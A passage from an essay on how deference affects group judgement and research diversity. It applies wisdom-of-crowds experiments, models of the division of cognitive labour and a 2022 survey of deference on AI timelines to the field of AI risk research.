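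Because of the experiment's results, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from all users in November 2015. Its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's for 57% of the stocks compared before the experiment, and for 64% after the change. Other things may have changed in the meantime, though Da and Huang compared the same stocks in the same quarters of the year. The improvement was largest for stocks with at most ten forecasters, and small enough to be chance for those with more than 30.

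Da and Huang also measured each user's influence, mainly by how often other users viewed their forecasts, with views from influential users counting for more. Influential users had made more forecasts, but their influence was unrelated to their average accuracy. The paper later describes them as more accurate, but gives no figures. Other users gave their own information even less weight when influential users had already made forecasts. If influential users raised their forecasts while a company's share price was falling, the final consensus tended to become less accurate, because later users repeated the mistake instead of offsetting it.

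Users on average gave their own information more weight than was best for their individual accuracy. Huemer warned that people overrate their own impressions, and these users did, but this probably improved their consensus.

### Experiments where influence did less harm

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered questions such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and were paid for every answer close to the truth. Depending on the question, after each round they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing about the others' answers.

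Despite the paper's title, seeing other people's answers did not make the group's average worse. Diversity of opinion fell sharply, while the group's error barely changed and perhaps fell slightly. By the identity, the students' individual errors must therefore have fallen on average.

Lorenz and colleagues worried about a different harm. As the students' estimates converged, the truth moved towards the edge of their range, and the students became more confident even though the group was no more accurate. The four people at the start show how this can mislead an outsider. Their first answers ran from 60 to 160, with the truth, 100, near the middle. After they deferred, their answers ran from 100 to 120, with the truth at the very bottom. Somebody who used that range to judge the uncertainty would plan for values between 100 and 120 and ignore anything lower.

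In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (2019), Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues tested many more kinds of question. They collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions on 50 topics, from the population of countries to the emotions on people's faces. Some people answered without help, while others saw the three most recent answers, the three answers given with the most confidence, or the crowd's running consensus.

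Seeing recent or confident answers made no significant difference to the crowd's performance. Seeing the consensus lowered the share of multiple-choice questions the crowd got right from 72% to 67%. For numerical questions, the result depends on the measure. The crowd's median answer beat 66% of individuals on average without help and 63% with the consensus on display, but its average error fell from 22% to 19% of the true value. Simoiu and colleagues emphasise the fall in rank, which was statistically significant.

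They also found something like a cascade. The first three people to answer a question saw no one else's answers, so luck determined whether it started well or badly. After a bad start, crowds that saw recent or confident answers recovered, but crowds that saw the running consensus did not. This was probably in part because the consensus accumulated early mistakes and passed them on, whereas a bad answer soon dropped off a list of the three most recent. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that people's estimates improved about equally whether they saw others' answers separately or as an average, so showing people an average is not harmful in itself.

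Influence can even improve the group's judgement. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to decentralised networks, centralised networks or a control condition without social influence. Everyone in a decentralised network has the same number of connections, while a few people in a centralised one have far more than the rest. Participants made numerical estimates and then revised them.

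In a study included in the dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) found that the mean became more accurate in decentralised networks. In centralised networks, the result depended on whether the people at the centre were accurate.

The pooled judgement of decentralised groups improved because people with better estimates revised them less. If everyone had moved the same proportion of the way towards the group's mean, the mean would not have changed. Suppose the four people at the start all see their mean of 105. The two who missed by 10 move 20% of the way towards it, and the two who missed by more move 60%. The estimates become 87, 93, 109 and 127, with a mean of 104, which is slightly closer to the truth even though nobody knew what it was. Becker notes that other researchers found the same pattern in the data of Lorenz and colleagues,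 where students with better estimates revised them less.

Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) published that reanalysis in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. They propose using people's resistance to influence to get better estimates from a group. They also warn that when most of a crowd leans the same way, influence concentrates the crowd's answers around the wrong value, which can be mistaken for agreement on the truth.

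### Why the results differ

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, point out that researchers often seem to disagree because some measure individuals and others measure groups. Applying the error identity before and after people talk gives

change in individual error = change in group error + change in diversity.

Discussion usually reduces diversity, so it helps individuals more than it helps the group, and it can help them while harming the group. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six published studies with 2,236 trials, in each of which one group answered one question. Diversity fell in 90% of them. In decentralised networks and in open discussion, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group got worse. In centralised networks whose groups got worse, revising was about as likely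 to hurt as to help. Even people who were usually among the most accurate tended to gain from hearing others. This is good evidence that deference helps individuals, although the measure of expertise was rough and the studies mostly concerned people exchanging answers as peers.

Pilgrim and Becker attribute the effect on the group to two tendencies. The first is calibration, which means that accurate people have more influence, and it usually helps the group. The second, which usually harms the group, is herding, their term for people close to the group's average having more influence.

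The two people who said 90 and 110 show how herding can do harm. They were equally far from the true value of 100, but 110 was closer to the group's mean of 105 and on the same side of the truth. If everybody moves 20% towards 110, the mean worsens from 105 to 106, whereas moving 20% towards 90 improves it to 102. Someone close to the average tends to share the group's error, while an equally accurate person on the other side of the truth can correct it. But a group can also follow an accurate dissenter too closely. If everybody moves 80% towards 90, the mean falls to 93, which is further from the truth than where it started.

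This explanation comes from a model in which people repeatedly average one another's estimates with fixed weights. Pilgrim and Becker couldn't test it directly, because the experiments didn't record how much influence each person had.

The effect of influence also depends on where the group starts. In the Zurich experiment, a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average far above most answers. The average first guess for the number of murders was 838, while the geometric mean, a better measure of the typical guess in such data, was 174. Students who moved towards the average therefore moved upwards, and a small move upwards helped because the typical guess was below the true figure of 198. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated this process and found that the same influence helps a group that starts too low and harms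 one that starts too high. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether influence is good or bad for crowds in general. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, similarly found in four datasets covering 2,885 people that the effect depended on the combination of how centralised the network was and how the initial estimates were spread.

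### How far these tasks resemble judgements about AI risk

Earnings forecasts have much in common with short-range forecasts about AI. If a hundred people predict next year's score on a test of AI systems, some will have private information, most will know what well-known forecasters expect, and all will be able to check the result within a year or so. Da and Huang's experiment gives some reason to collect such predictions before showing people the consensus. It is less relevant to estimates of P(doom) or the date of human-level AI, because forecasters get no quarterly results to learn from.

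This lack of feedback also weakens the most hopeful result. Decentralised groups improved because people with better estimates changed them less. People guessing the number of sweets in a jar may have a fair sense of how good they are at it. In AI risk, whether people hold firm may depend more on their temperament or on how publicly they have committed to a view. If firmness is unrelated to accuracy, discussion among equals will on average leave the group's mean unchanged, and if the most stubborn people are the least accurate, it will make the mean worse.

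If Sam Clarke was right that AI risk timelines rely on perhaps ten people, the field resembles the centralised networks more than a network of equals, and its pooled judgement will be about as good as those people's. Whether that is better than the pooled judgement newcomers would reach without them depends on how similar the newcomers' errors would be. On the AI forecasts that Todd scored, the public mostly erred in the same direction, so moving towards the AI experts would have improved its average, but moving towards the superforecasters would have improved it little.

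Estimates of P(doom) are skewed too, like the guesses in Zurich. Suppose four researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their ordinary average is about 15%, but their geometric mean is under 3%. If newcomers hear only that the average is 15% and move towards it, most people in a group like this will raise their estimates, though nobody has found new evidence. Which average is better is debatable, but a survey that publishes only one of them, without the individual answers, will push readers' estimates in a particular direction.

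In most of the experiments, people exchanged numbers, whereas newcomers to AI risk also hear arguments. In a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, included in Becker's review of earlier research, small groups that discussed a question gave more accurate estimates than larger groups of independent people. The participants said they had exchanged reasons as well as figures. An older experiment found that talking helped and written feedback didn't, though it may have been too small to detect a benefit from writing. So a newcomer who changes her mind after examining an expert's argument may improve the pooled judgement more than the numerical experiments suggest, provided the arguments she hears are not all one-sided.

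Many decisions in the field are also choices between a few options, such as whether to join a project or abandon a line of research, and the evidence on these is less encouraging. In Simoiu and colleagues' study, seeing the consensus made people's multiple-choice answers worse on both measures. The cascade model also applies directly to people who see where others work but not why. Becker suggests that discussion may strengthen a wrong majority on yes-or-no questions, because confidence seems to correlate with accuracy only when the majority is already right. This is a conjecture, since he found almost no experiments on how influence affects groups answering such questions.

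In all these experiments, the researchers counted every participant's answer equally. Nobody combines the views of everyone working on AI risk in this way. If a funder asks ten senior researchers what to support and ignores everybody else, newcomers can defer completely without affecting that funder's average. Their deference does harm when somebody counts their views in a survey, takes their agreement as further evidence, or could have learned something from them. It may also do harm later, when some of the newcomers are among the senior researchers funders consult. If they formed their views by copying the same experts, averaging their answers will not cancel their errors.

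## Whether trying different approaches requires people who disagree

TsviBT worried that people who copy the same experts will also do the same work, leaving other options untried. But people who share an opinion can still divide the work. A field has diversity of belief when its members disagree about which approach is best, and diversity of effort when they work on different approaches. If a field can have diverse effort without disagreement, widespread deference will do much less harm to exploration.

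In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April, the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment, and the evidence now favours his chemistry by the same margin. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and all switch to Lavoisier's chemistry when they hear the result. None of them has reasoned badly, but anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted some chemists working on each theory when the evidence was so close.

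### Dividing the work when everyone agrees

Suppose 100 researchers can work on method A or method B, and they all agree that A is better. If *n* people work on A, it succeeds with probability 0.8*n*/(*n* + 20). For B, the probability is 0.4*n*/(*n* + 20), half as high for the same number of people. The methods succeed or fail independently, and the field needs only one success.

If everyone works on A, the chance of success is 0.8 × 100/120, or 66.7%. If 20 people move to B, A's chance falls to 64%, but B now has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one method works is 1 − 0.36 × 0.8, or 71.2%.

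| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one method works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 95 | 5 | 68.8% |
| 80 | 20 | 71.2% |
| 74 | 26 | 71.3% |
| 50 | 50 | 69.4% |
| 38 | 62 | 66.8% |
| 0 | 100 | 33.3% |

The best split is 74 to 26, but any split that puts between 38 and 99 people on A is better than having everyone there.

Splitting researchers between A and B helps because each extra person on A adds less than the one before. The hundredth adds about 0.1 percentage points to the field's chance of success, whereas the same person working alone on B would add about 0.6. In a field of 16 researchers or fewer, everyone should work on A, because even the last person to join it adds at least as much as they would alone on B.

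The methods also have to fail for different reasons. If B could work only in cases where A worked too, moving 20 people to B would lower the field's chance to 64%. Several ways of making AI safe might fail for the same reason, for instance if they all need more years of work than turn out to be available.

Kitcher uses slightly different formulas and assumes that at most one method can succeed. In his simplest case, *n* workers give a method a chance of *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance with unlimited labour and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. If *N* people are available and the methods have limits *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *p*₁ the larger, the best number for the better method is

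(*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

This is less than *N* whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. So a field should split if it is large, if its methods respond quickly to more workers, or if the methods are about equally promising.

He also considers two rival theories, one of which is true. Suppose the better-supported theory is true with probability *q*. If everyone works on it, the field gains *u* when it is true and loses *u* when it is false, so the expected gain is (2*q* − 1)*u*. If the field instead divides its labour to give both theories a fair trial, researchers have some probability of solving the true theory's problems. That would settle the dispute, but the gain would be smaller because the labour was divided. If that probability is 50% and the smaller gain is 0.6*u*, the expected gain from splitting is 0.3*u*, which is better unless *q* is above 65%. If the delay does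 so much harm that settling the dispute gains the field only 0.2*u*, the threshold falls to 55%. People who expect powerful AI soon therefore have more reason to work only on the theory they think is more likely.

None of this requires anyone to believe in the less promising option. But Kitcher points out that a researcher whose only goal is to discover the truth herself will pursue the theory most likely to be true. Working on the less likely theory makes sense only if a researcher cares what the whole field discovers, or if something else draws her to it.

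### Credit, laboratories and funders

Ambition might be enough to make people try different approaches, even if they agree on which is best. Suppose each method that succeeds brings a prize, which is equally likely to go to anyone who worked on it. If all 100 people work on A, each has a 0.67% chance of a prize, while someone who moves to B alone has a 1.9% chance. People will keep moving until 73 or 74 are left on A, when nobody can gain by switching. This is almost exactly the best split, even though they all think A is the better method and none of them cares about the field.

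The close match is partly luck. With Kitcher's formula, if *p*₁ is 0.6, *p*₂ is 0.3, *k* is 0.05 and there are 100 prize-seeking researchers, 72 of them choose the better method, when the best number is 57. They still have an 81% chance of success, compared with 83% at the best split and 60% if they all choose the better method.

In science, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way of allocating researchers among programmes to benefit society as much as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, his argument extends Kitcher's by showing that the custom can divide labour even better. The encyclopedia adds that the custom rewards being first more than being careful, and gives people little credit for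 checking someone else's result.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman objected in 2018 that researchers who love the truth don't need a prize to make them try different approaches. If they are happy for anybody to make the discovery, they will go wherever they can add most, which in the example means leaving A for B. So neither disagreement nor selfishness is necessary. But they need to know where everyone else is working. If all 100 notice at the same moment that A is crowded and move to B, the field's chance of success falls to 33%.

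Prize-seekers need this information too. Kitcher assumes that they can see how many people are working on each method and how likely each method is to succeed, and he defends this as a normal idealisation. Michael Weisberg reports on a project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models are too fragile to show that credit for being first ensures the best division of labour.

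Competition for credit also fails to spread researchers across methods when a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher considers methods whose chances of success rise slowly as the first people join, then quickly, then level off. Suppose two such methods each need 30 people to reach their full chance of success, which is 50% for the better method and 30% for the other. With 100 people on the better method, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. Someone who leaves alone has only a 0.1% chance, so everybody stays, and the field succeeds half the time. But if the head of a laboratory moves six people to the other method together, each has a 0.52% chance, and others then gain by joining them. The field settles at 63 to 37, with both methods fully staffed and an 80% chance of success. A newcomer who doubts the popular approach is in the same position as the person who leaves alone. She may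 be right that the field neglects another method and still waste her time on it unless others join her.

Credit may work less well as an incentive in AI risk than in chemistry, where a proposed structure for a molecule can be recognised as right or wrong. A researcher who makes today's AI models behave better can get credit whether or not the method would work on much stronger models. Newcomers who seek credit will probably spread out only across approaches that produce visible results.

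A funder could get people to work on B by paying them. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science can bring about the division of labour, so it doesn't depend only on an invisible hand. People may do poor work on a method they don't believe in, and Neel Nanda ranks motivation first among his reasons for forming his own view. But in the worked example, moving 20 people to B is worthwhile even if they achieve only as much as five enthusiasts. Some people may also be able to commit to a theory without believing it, as Fleisher's endorsers do.

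The harder problem for a funder is that she can assign people only to approaches she has heard of and is willing to pay for. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks the field was better off for having them, even if they were unreasonable. A wise funder could have supported du Toit while agreeing with the geophysicists, but one who deferred to them might have stopped funding him. Du Toit believed the theory, so he didn't need a funder to tell him it was worth pursuing.

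### Ten researchers with ten views

Nanda gives an example in which effort is diverse but belief is not. Ten good AI safety researchers each believe in a different research agenda. A newcomer who can't tell which of them is right should give each a 10% chance of being right. But Nanda thinks the newcomer would get much more research done by picking one of the ten at random, adopting that person's views completely and working on their agenda. He considers this the better plan even if only one of the ten is right.

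Whether a newcomer should commit to one research agenda or split her time among several depends on how her output grows with the time she spends. Suppose one of ten agendas is right and she can't tell which. Her output on the right one is the square of the share of her time she gives it, because she spends a long time learning before she is useful. If she commits to one agenda, she has a 10% chance of producing 1 unit, for an expected output of 0.1. If she gives each a tenth of her time, she is certain to produce 0.01. If her output were proportional to her time, both plans would have an expected output of 0.1. Nanda's advice therefore relies on a person's returns increasing as she specialises, while the argument for splitting a field relies on a method's returns diminishing as people join it. Both are plausible, since a researcher may need a year to become useful and the hundredth person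 on a project may still add less than the tenth.

If 100 newcomers follow this advice by rolling a ten-sided die, each agenda gets about ten people, and any given agenda has only a 2% chance of getting fewer than five. The newcomers spread out even though they all have the same beliefs.

Few newcomers choose at random. Nanda wants every safety researcher with an idea for an agenda to get funding and enough people to pursue it, even when he thinks the idea is no good. His advice to choose a project by personal fit spreads newcomers out if their talents differ. If most of them have the same training, or take a project's size as a sign of its quality, they will crowd into the same projects, as in the earlier model of an information cascade. When those projects fill up, some newcomers will go elsewhere, but only to other projects that are hiring.

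Newcomers also have to weigh how soon their work will bring results. The organisational theorist James March argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that exploration suffers because its rewards are less certain, come later and often go to other people. He thought that people who learn from experience therefore drift towards exploitation, and that each success makes the familiar option more attractive. A newcomer who joins an established AI safety project may have a publication within a year, while one who starts a strange project may have nothing to show an employer, even if it was the better choice for the field. On balance, newcomers left to themselves will probably crowd into the same approaches more than they should, though not as completely as Kitcher's chemists.

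The philosophers Weisberg and Muldoon simulated the choice between following and exploring by putting imaginary researchers on a landscape where height represents the importance of a problem. They argued that a mixture of followers, who work near other people, and mavericks, who avoid them, does better than either type alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the criticisms of their main result as convincing, but reports that Johanna Thoma and Samuli Pöyhönen found a similar benefit in modified versions of the model.

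### An organisation that learns from its members

March also modelled how people and an organisation learn from each other, and the model describes the trade-off a newcomer makes when she defers. Members improve by adopting the organisation's beliefs, but the organisation can improve only by learning from members who haven't yet adopted them.

In the model, reality consists of 30 facts, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The organisation has 50 members. Each starts with a random belief about each fact, which can be +1, −1 or 0, meaning no opinion. The organisation also has a code, which is its body of accepted beliefs and starts with no opinion on anything. In every period, two things happen at once:

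1. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, she adopts it with probability *p*₁, the socialisation rate.
2. The organisation identifies the members who are right about more facts than the code. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, the code may change to match them. It stays as it was with probability (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *p*₂ is the organisation's learning rate and *k* is the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who don't.

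If *p*₂ is 0.5 and *k* is 3, for example, the code has an 87.5% chance of changing. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. The members' beliefs always end up identical to the code, whether correct or not, and learning then stops.

Since the code is usually more accurate than the average member, each member gains by adopting it quickly. But the organisation ends up knowing more when members adopt it slowly, because they keep correct beliefs that the code doesn't yet contain. It does best when it learns quickly from members who are slow to adopt the code. At a socialisation rate of 0.9, a member who disagrees with the code keeps her belief for about 1.1 periods on average, compared with ten at a rate of 0.1.

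March then mixed fast learners (rate 0.9) with slow learners (rate 0.1). For any average rate, a mixed organisation ended up with more knowledge than one whose members all learned at that average. Before everyone converged, the slow learners contributed most of the extra knowledge but the fast learners benefited most from it, so March saw no obvious reason for anyone to volunteer to be slow.

He introduces newcomers through turnover. In each period, every member leaves with probability *p*₃, and someone with random beliefs replaces them. These recruits know less on average than the people they replace. If members adopt the code slowly, turnover makes the code less accurate. But if they adopt it quickly, moderate turnover makes the code more accurate, and people who stay for some time also end up knowing more. Most of what longer-serving members know is already in the code, whereas a recruit's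 correct beliefs are more likely to be new to the organisation.

Turnover matters even more if the facts change. If each fact has a 2% chance of reversing in each period, an organisation without turnover learns only until its members all agree with the code. With no one left who disagrees, it then becomes steadily less accurate until it does no better than chance. Replacing 10% of the members each period prevents this.

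The benefit depends on recruits whose beliefs are independent of the code. March warns that the benefit would be much smaller if the organisation chose recruits who already agreed with it. A training programme in AI risk may lose part of this benefit if it selects applicants for how well they know the standard arguments.

### Exact results and replications

Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced the model to a single fact that can be worked out exactly. Suppose the code is wrong and only one member is right. In each period the organisation learns from her with probability *q*, and she adopts the code's mistake with probability *p*. If the organisation learns first, or if both happen in the same period, the truth eventually spreads to everyone. If she gives in first, nobody is left who knows it. The truth survives with probability

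*q* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

When *q* is 0.5, the truth survives 91% of the time if she defers slowly (at a rate of 0.1) and 53% of the time if she defers quickly (at a rate of 0.9).

His formula for two correct members shows why a mixture of rates helps. If each gives in at a rate of 0.5, the truth survives 76% of the time. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is the same, but the truth survives 91% of the time. The slow member alone would have done almost as well, so the fast one could defer almost at once without doing much harm. A field may therefore need only a few people who resist its consensus, as long as at least one of them is right.

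Other researchers have rebuilt March's full model. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, added several realistic features and again found that a little turnover helps and offsets the harm from rapid socialisation. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, ran each setting 10,000 times and confirmed the main pattern. When they later saw March's program, they found steps he hadn't described in his article, but leaving them out made only a minor difference.

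Chanda and colleagues also found a condition under which March's result reverses and the organisation does better when most members learn fast. In March's version, a member starts out right about a third of the facts, wrong about a third and undecided on the rest. Chanda and colleagues replaced 15% of each member's starting beliefs with wrong ones, so that members were wrong about 43% of the facts and right about 28%. The organisation ended up knowing less than 40% of the facts, compared with over 70% before. By the end of the second period, the code was wrong about 84% of the facts. Slow learners then spent a long time exposed to these errors and lost their correct beliefs.

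So newcomers who hold out against a consensus help when their own beliefs are about as likely to be right as wrong, but may do harm when those beliefs are more likely to be wrong, as with pooled judgements. On a question where popular culture misleads nearly everyone in the same way, such as what a dangerous AI would look like, quick deference could be better for both the field and the newcomer.

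The replications themselves show why it helps to work without seeing the expert's answer. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, argue that checking a simulation properly requires rebuilding it from the published description without looking at the original program. In *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, Chanda (2021) explains that people who read the program first tend to accept the author's interpretation of an ambiguous sentence and dismiss discrepancies as unimportant detail. If they rebuild the model without the program and get different numbers, they have to find out why.

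### When researchers see one another's results

Zollman, one of Mayo-Wilson's co-authors, used a similar model in papers from 2007 and 2010. Researchers in the model see their neighbours' results, and each tries whichever option she thinks is better. Groups with more connections settled on the worse option more often, because news of a run of bad luck with the better option reached everyone and they all stopped testing it.

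As a simplified example, suppose five researchers know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and each researcher starts by thinking that 60% is three times as likely as 40%. Every success with B multiplies these odds by 1.5, and every failure divides them by 1.5. A researcher will therefore give up on B once its failures outnumber its successes by three.

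Suppose B's true success rate is 60%. The chance that failures ever outnumber successes by three is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%. If the researchers take turns and everyone sees every result, they share a single tally, so there is a 30% chance that all five mistakenly abandon B for good. If they work separately, they are no more accurate individually, and each still has a 30% chance of abandoning B, but the chance that all five do is only 0.2%. Those who persist can later show their results to the others.

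Stubbornness has a similar effect. A researcher who starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of B gives up only when B's failures outnumber its successes by six. If B is good, the chance of that is 9%. But if B succeeds only 40% of the time, she will try it 30 times on average before giving up, compared with 15 times for someone who starts at 3 to 1. Isolation also wastes effort. Five researchers who share results need about 15 trials in total to reject a bad option, while five who work alone need about 75.

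This is compatible with the earlier remedy for information cascades, publishing the evidence as well as the choice, because the models differ in how people get evidence. In the cascade model, each newcomer gets a private signal whatever the others do, so sharing the signals can only help. In Zollman's models, people learn about an option only by trying it, so shared evidence also determines what evidence anyone collects next. A field can get the benefits of both shared evidence and varied approaches if people share everything they find but some of them keep testing the option that looks worse.

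Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that the benefit of having fewer connections is less general than it first appeared. It arises mainly when the problem is hard because there are few researchers, each experiment is small and the options are nearly equally good. The simplified case is consistent with this, since the five researchers have only about a 3% chance of abandoning B if they pool 50 results, ten from each, before anyone reconsiders. AI risk may well be hard in this sense, since the field is small and informative results are scarce, but this is a guess.

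Reducing connections between researchers is also an unattractive way to keep options open, because it deprives them of useful evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other things that preserve variety for a while, including stubbornness and demographic diversity. It also cites work by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, and a 2023 review by Jingyi Wu and O'Connor, on using grants to do this. A funder who pays two of the five researchers to keep testing B can prevent a premature consensus without anyone hiding or ignoring results. She should eventually stop paying, since permanent variety would keep people working on a method the evidence has ruled out.

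Pressure to conform makes things worse. In other simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people who want to agree with their neighbours often don't pass on good evidence against the prevailing view. Such conformity is closer to deference than the sharing of results in Zollman's models is. A newcomer who uses the standard method because everyone else does produces no results for the alternative, even if she suspects it is better.

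### Knowing which approach worked

All these models assume that people eventually get reliable feedback. The simulated researchers in Zollman's model see whether each trial succeeded, and the success rates never change. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues assume the same but admit that this may be unrealistic, since a discovery can happen only once. In AI risk, nobody can yet test a method on much stronger systems, so researchers who share their results may become more confident without learning more about which method is better.

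March's model also assumes, less obviously, that the organisation always knows which members are more accurate than its code, even though neither it nor its members ever observe reality. If it instead followed the majority of all its members, it would learn nothing on average, because their starting beliefs are as often wrong as right. Slow deference would then keep their beliefs varied for longer, but the organisation would have no way to use that variety.

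When feedback is weaker, deferring slowly matters more but is less likely to succeed. Suppose that in Jo's version *q* is 0.05 instead of 0.5, so the organisation rarely recognises the one correct member. If she defers slowly, the truth survives 34% of the time, compared with 91% before. If she defers quickly, it survives only 6% of the time. Jo's organisation also never mistakes a wrong member for a right one, whereas a field without clear feedback sometimes would.

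The simplest argument for splitting the work also depends on feedback. With 80 people on A and 20 on B, at least one method works 71.2% of the time, but this helps only if people then use the one that works. If they can't tell which one works, they should choose A, which works 64% of the time with 80 people on it but would work 66.7% of the time with everyone on it. Splitting is worthwhile if they can recognise at least 37% of the cases in which only B works, provided they never discard A when it works.

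Researchers don't need to know which of two methods works if they can use both at once and either would be enough. Some AI safety methods might combine like this, such as one that makes a system less likely to misbehave and another that catches misbehaviour before it does damage. Rival theories of what makes AI dangerous can't always be combined, because acting on one may mean neglecting the other. When theories conflict in this way, a newcomer who finds a way to test which is right may do more for the field than one who joins the less popular side.

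## How far people working on AI risk defer, and where they have erred together

The harm deference does to a field depends on how many members defer, whom they follow, and whether those people are right. In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The 91 respondents could also name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

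### Whom people named in 2022

In Clarke's *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had built a well-known model of when AI might match human abilities, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy came next, each with at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone ranked below the four. The results barely changed when Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

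The five leading names represent fewer than five independent views, because some of these people reason from similar assumptions. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's model in one cluster, Yudkowsky and his institute in a second, and Kokotajlo in a third. Kokotajlo's views may not be fully separate from the first cluster. In a later online discussion, participants disagreed about whether his work built on Cotra's model, and one recalled replacing the numbers in her spreadsheet with more plausible ones and getting a median of about 2030. Someone who does this chooses their own inputs but keeps the model's structure, so any mistake in that structure will affect both forecasts.

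In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke suspected that everybody's knowledge of timelines came from perhaps ten people. These results partly fit that suspicion, though he found more variety than he had expected. Respondents also gave less weight than he expected to Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts, and to large surveys of AI researchers. He approved, because many researchers in those surveys seemed to hold inconsistent views and forecasting is not their job. Lewis would probably have objected, because he wanted newcomers to look beyond their community's own leaders.

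Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not resemble other forum users, let alone everyone who works on AI risk. Respondents named the people they deferred to but didn't say how much they deferred, so someone who took nearly all of her date from Cotra gave the same answer as someone who moved only a little towards Cotra's date. Respondents may also have differed in what they counted as deferring rather than judging for themselves.

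"Myself" is the hardest answer to interpret. Clarke suspected that people with their own view were keener to respond, partly because having one is considered cool. A commenter added that even anonymous respondents might not want to admit to themselves that they lacked one, and suggested reading the results as whom people *claim* to defer to. One respondent later suspected that they had mistakenly credited themselves with an independent view. What had felt independent was partly confusion, partly disagreement with other people's methods, and partly beliefs picked up from friends and influenced indirectly by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

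Clarke also suspected that some of the less prominent people on the list were deferring to the leaders. This could change the result a great deal. Suppose that 40 of the 91 had put Cotra first, 40 had put themselves first and 11 had put someone else first. Cotra's share would be 44%. But if half of those who put themselves first had absorbed her date without noticing, and the other 11 had all chosen people who relied on her, then 78% would be relying on her directly or indirectly.

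The leaders also defer to others. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, because they understand the same arguments and have more hands-on experience with the newest systems. Anyone who averages her date with Greenblatt's will therefore count some of his judgement twice. Her shift also makes the 2022 ranking a poor guide to whom people follow now.

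### A strategic mistake and who was to blame

Yudkowsky trailed Cotra on timelines, but he had influenced the field for much longer. Modern work on alignment grew from his writing, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and he founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) 25 years ago. In *The problem of graceful deference*, TsviBT partly blames this influence for a mistake that many people made together, which was to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build human-level AI.

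TsviBT gives a personal example from about 2016, when people would ask why TsviBT worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. TsviBT would explain that the subject might show what kinds of agent are possible, and so eventually how to set an AI's values. TsviBT still thinks this explanation was true and useful, but wishes they had answered that Yudkowsky worked on decision theory, that it seemed interesting, and that they knew some maths.

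Wei Dai replied with a list of Yudkowsky's errors that Dai considered obvious at the time and had written against. Yudkowsky aimed to solve the problem by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race. He thought a small team could win that race while also doing the extra work of making its AI safe. He expected faster progress than anyone achieved on hard problems such as decision theory, which is still unsolved about 16 years later. He concentrated on takeover by misaligned AI and neglected other risks. He wrote very confidently and didn't explicitly discourage people from deferring to him too much.

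Wei Dai objected at the time, so his list can't be dismissed as hindsight. But this doesn't show that a newcomer could have known to listen to him, because any leader who turns out to be wrong will have had some critic who was right. To compare the two men's judgement, we would also need to look at Wei Dai's warnings that didn't come true.

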